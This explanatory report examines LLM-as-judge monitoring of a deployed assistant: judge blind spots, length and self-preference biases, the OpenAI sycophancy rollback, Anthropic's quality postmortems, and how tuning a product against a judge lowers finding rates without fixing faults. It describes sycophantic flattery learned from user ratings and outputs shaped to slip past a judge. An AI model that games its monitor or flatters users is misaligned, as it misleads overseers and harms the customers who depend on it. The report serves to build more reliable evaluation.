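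Tied scores can hide a decline in quality. If a judge gives a report the same score with and without an invented citation, the agent could start inventing citations without changing the monitored scores. But the inserted faults were small and the records were long, so judges would probably do better on blatant failures. A rubric with a specific item for invented citations might also catch more of them than general quality scores do.

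Judges did better when they read one step or passage at a time. GPT-5.4's pass rate on faulty reasoning rose from 37.1% to 55.7%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 24.1% to 55.4%. Reading the whole record worked better for faults that depend on context, such as drifting away from the question. The retailer could have its judge read each message and then the whole conversation, although every extra verdict adds another chance of a false finding.

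Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Failures at Automating the Identification of Poor Quality Outputs*, asked panels of judge models and paid online workers to pick out the rare poor texts among AI-written ones. Both groups found this hard, but the models did better overall. Panels of cheaper models agreed less with the developers' own judgements than panels of leading models did.

Automated tests miss some problems too. In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study of code that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects. The benchmark grades code by running tests, without a judge model. METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or an AI had written each patch.

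The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after METR adjusted for their strictness. They rejected some for poor style, but others broke other code or didn't solve the problem. Claude Opus 4 failed fewer tests than the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work, because many of the extra passing patches were badly written. Someone who tracked only test failures would have overestimated the improvement. METR adds that the agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human developer normally would.

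### Preferences for length and for related models

A judge can also respond to features of an answer that have little to do with its quality. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions that doctors had asked in practice. The same models then scored and ranked all the answers without knowing which model had written each one. On average, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher out of eight and scored 0.59 points more on a scale from 0 to 5. Longer answers may deserve some of this advantage because they can be more complete. A planned review by doctors is unfinished.

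*PRIMEAPE* (2026) gives clearer evidence of a bias toward longer answers. When people had rated two answers as equally good but a judge picked a winner, it picked the longer one 68.7% of the time. The figure ranged from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish.

Length bias also varies between judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared answers with longer versions that were no better. Three judges preferred the longer versions, while a Claude judge slightly preferred the originals. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges on one widely used benchmark, but it warns against assuming the same for other tasks and rubrics. The retailer can test its own judge by padding some old replies without adding information and having the judge score both versions.

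Judges may also favour models related to themselves. In Ansari and colleagues' study, every judge ranked its own answers higher than the other judges ranked them. The average difference was 1.22 places, ranging from 0.32 for one Qwen model to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Telling the judges which model wrote each answer reduced the difference slightly, so hiding the names does not protect against this bias. The researchers used ranks rather than scores because some judges score more harshly than others. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers lower scores than the other judges did, but still ranked them 2.22 places higher.

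Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, found a similar preference when no judge evaluated its own answers. They used older open models from four families and collected 9,312 verdicts on pairs of answers. Support for a family's answers was 6.7 percentage points higher when the judge came from that family. Text from the same family was also more predictable to the judges, and adjusting for this reduced the estimated effect by 61%, so judges may prefer writing that is familiar to them.

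The closest evidence to a finding rate comes from *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety. Judges from the Claude, Gemini and GPT families were modestly less likely to mark replies from their own family "Unacceptable", after adjustments for each judge's strictness and each model's failure rate. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that one small Gemma model overestimated its own score on a health benchmark by nearly 11 points. Llama models showed no strong self-preference, and the bias was smaller for criteria that were easier to verify.

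Some of the measured self-preference may arise because a judge that can't solve a problem may approve a wrong answer, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) controlled for this by using answers from other models of similar ability. This removed almost all of the apparent self-preference on a set of mathematics problems, but 7 of 11 models still showed a significant preference on a general multiple-choice exam.

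This leniency, like the shared mistakes that Kim and colleagues found, matters most for the weekly chart when the retailer switches to an assistant more closely related to its judge.

### OpenAI's flattering update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update made the model much more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put ChatGPT's weekly users at 500 million.

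The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check, and that user ratings can favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI's pre-launch tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. None of these tests measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI went ahead with the launch because the other results were positive. Over the next two days, early usage, user feedback and internal signals made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the Sunday and began a full rollback on the Monday.

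It then started adding sycophancy tests to its launch process. It also committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when its measurements look good, and to giving hands-on testing more weight.

### Anthropic's bugs in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. One bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English replies. The third sometimes made the system discard the most likely next word.

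Users began reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic found these reports hard to distinguish from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation only in late August, after the reports became more frequent and persistent. Its own evaluations had not detected the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations they needed to read.

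The first bug initially affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. Even if all of those had produced faulty answers, the finding rate of a judge like the retailer's would have risen by only about 0.6 percentage points, too little for the retailer to detect reliably by comparing two weeks. After a routine change to how Anthropic distributed its traffic, the bug affected 16% of requests in the worst hour on 31 August. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same wrong server, so some people had repeated problems while others noticed nothing.

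Anthropic responded by developing more sensitive evaluations and committing to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. It also added checks for unexpected characters and promised better tools for investigating user reports.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three other changes that affected Claude Code in the spring of 2026. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to make responses faster. On 26 March, it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning from any session that had been idle for more than an hour. On 16 April, it told Claude to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, no more than 100 words in a final reply.

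Anthropic's tests had shown that less reasoning would make Claude slightly less capable, and Anthropic accepted that loss. Human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and staff use of the product did not catch the bug. Weeks of testing showed no harm from the word limits. Users noticed the decline first, and neither internal use nor evaluations initially reproduced it. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from Claude's instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed that the word limits caused a 3% drop.

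Anthropic reversed all three changes by 20 April. It now runs a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's instructions, and it promised gradual releases for changes that might make Claude less capable. It also said more of its staff would use the same version as the public.

Companies write reports like these about problems that their tests missed, so the three cases can't show how often internal evaluation fails. None of the reports gives a judge's finding rate on live traffic. A judge with a rubric about flattery might have caught OpenAI's problem within a day. The bug that deleted Claude's reasoning would have been harder to catch, because it affected only sessions that people had left and resumed, and each reply could look reasonable by itself.

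### A judge's score that rose as other measures fell

One Claude Code user had a judge running during the April 2026 episode. *I Was Running Broken AI for 5 Days* describes a log of automated work sessions. Each session had a score from a judge that read the transcript, and a separate grade for what the session had achieved.

| | 8–15 April | 16–20 April (word limits) | 21–23 April |
|---|---|---|---|
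| Sessions | 84 | 171 | 51 |
| Judge's score | 0.604 | 0.716 | 0.730 |
| Achievement grade | 0.712 | 0.655 | 0.640 |
| Items delivered per session | 11.6 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| Minutes per session | 23.7 | 10.2 | 11.6 |

The judge's score rose by almost a fifth while the number of items delivered fell by nearly half. One possible explanation in the log is that the judge gave higher scores to output that was shorter rather than better. Another is that somebody replaced or adjusted the judge in mid-April, which could explain the whole rise.

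The other measures didn't recover after Anthropic removed the word limits, so the limits may not have caused their fall. Anthropic also released Claude Opus 4.7 on 16 April, and the log groups all Opus sessions together. If the user moved to the new model that day, one would expect a lasting change. The kind of work may also have changed. The log is therefore only anecdotal evidence that a judge's score and the work delivered can move in opposite directions. Running the current judge on the transcripts from early April would at least show whether the judge had changed.

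### Tuning a product to please its judge

A team that has a finding rate will try to lower it. This makes the rate weaker evidence of quality, because the team can lower it without fixing any faults.

In the retailer's first week, the judge made 115 findings, 16 of them real. If the retailer fixed all 20 faults in the sample, including the four that the judge missed, the judge would still wrongly mark 5% of the 2,000 conversations, so findings would fall by 13%, to 100. If the retailer instead changed the assistant's style so that the judge wrongly marked half as many sound conversations, findings would fall by 43%, to about 66, but customers would get just as many faulty answers.

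A team that keeps the changes that lower the rate most will therefore tend to keep changes that get favorable verdicts from the judge, and some of these may do harm. For example, if the assistant gave wrong deadlines in a more official tone, the judge might miss more of them, and customers might be more likely to believe them.

Chance can also make a version look better than it is. Suppose the retailer tries 20 equally good versions of the assistant's prompt, each with a true finding rate of 5.75%, and the judge reads 2,000 conversations for each. The lowest of the 20 measured rates would be about 4.8% on average. Testing that version again on new conversations would correct this error, but it wouldn't reveal a style that leads the judge to miss problems, because the same judge would read the new conversations.

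Wang and colleagues tested judges on a similar kind of selection. They gave a judge an original record and four to seven faulty versions of it, and counted a success only if the original got the highest score. Judges did worse at this than at comparing the original with one faulty version. Some drop is inevitable because the original has to outscore more versions, but a team that tries many prompts faces the same difficulty, since each new version is another chance for a faulty one to score well.

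OpenAI's flattering update shows the risk of using the same kind of signal for training and testing. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training. Its pre-launch trial with users also relied partly on such ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval was likely to do well in that trial.

The retailer can protect itself by keeping some evidence out of the tuning process. It could use one judge to choose between prompts and another to monitor live traffic, although the two may share some errors. A better check is to have people label random samples of outputs from before and after the change, without knowing which is which. If the finding rate has fallen by 40% but the human estimate of the fault rate has barely changed, the retailer has mostly tuned its assistant to the judge.

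### What other signals can add

Complaints can reveal faults that nobody thought to put in a rubric. Anthropic says that specific, reproducible examples from users helped it find and fix the problems of April 2026. But the number of complaints depends on more than quality. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a common explanation for the complaints about GPT-4, that people notice more of a model's limitations as they use it more. People who hear a rumour that a model has got worse may also complain about mistakes they would once have ignored. And people may be pleased with answers that are bad for them, as OpenAI found.

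Retries are more common than complaints and take customers no extra effort to report. The retailer could count how many customers rephrase a question, or write again about the same order within a week. A rise may mean that the first answers are getting worse or that parcels are arriving late. A fall can be misleading too, since customers who give up don't write again. Customers also don't retry after a wrong answer that sounds right.

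Task completion is closer to what the customer wants. The retailer can use ordinary code to compare every refund the assistant recorded as complete with the payment records. The check can run on all 40,000 conversations and doesn't depend on a judge model's preferences. But it can't show whether the customer was entitled to the refund, and many conversations have no recorded outcome. METR's study shows the same weakness in software tests, which passed code that maintainers would have rejected.

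Human readers can notice problems that no measurement covers, as OpenAI's expert testers did, but they also disagree with each other. When METR gave its maintainers 47 patches by human programmers that the projects had already accepted, the maintainers approved only 68%. Two researchers compared 400 pairs of answers for Awuni and colleagues and agreed on only 66.5%. Given this disagreement, a few extra faults found by one reader in one week are weak evidence that quality has declined.

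These signals are most useful when they conflict with the judge's verdicts. Suppose 200 customers complain about the assistant in a week. Most of their conversations won't be in the 5% sample, but the retailer can run the judge on all 200 for about 31 cents at the price Li assumes. It should have people read the conversations that the judge passed. Some will be complaints about slow couriers, and others will contain faults the rubric doesn't cover. The retailer can use these conversations to improve the rubric, but not to estimate its fault rate, because customers who complain aren't a random sample.
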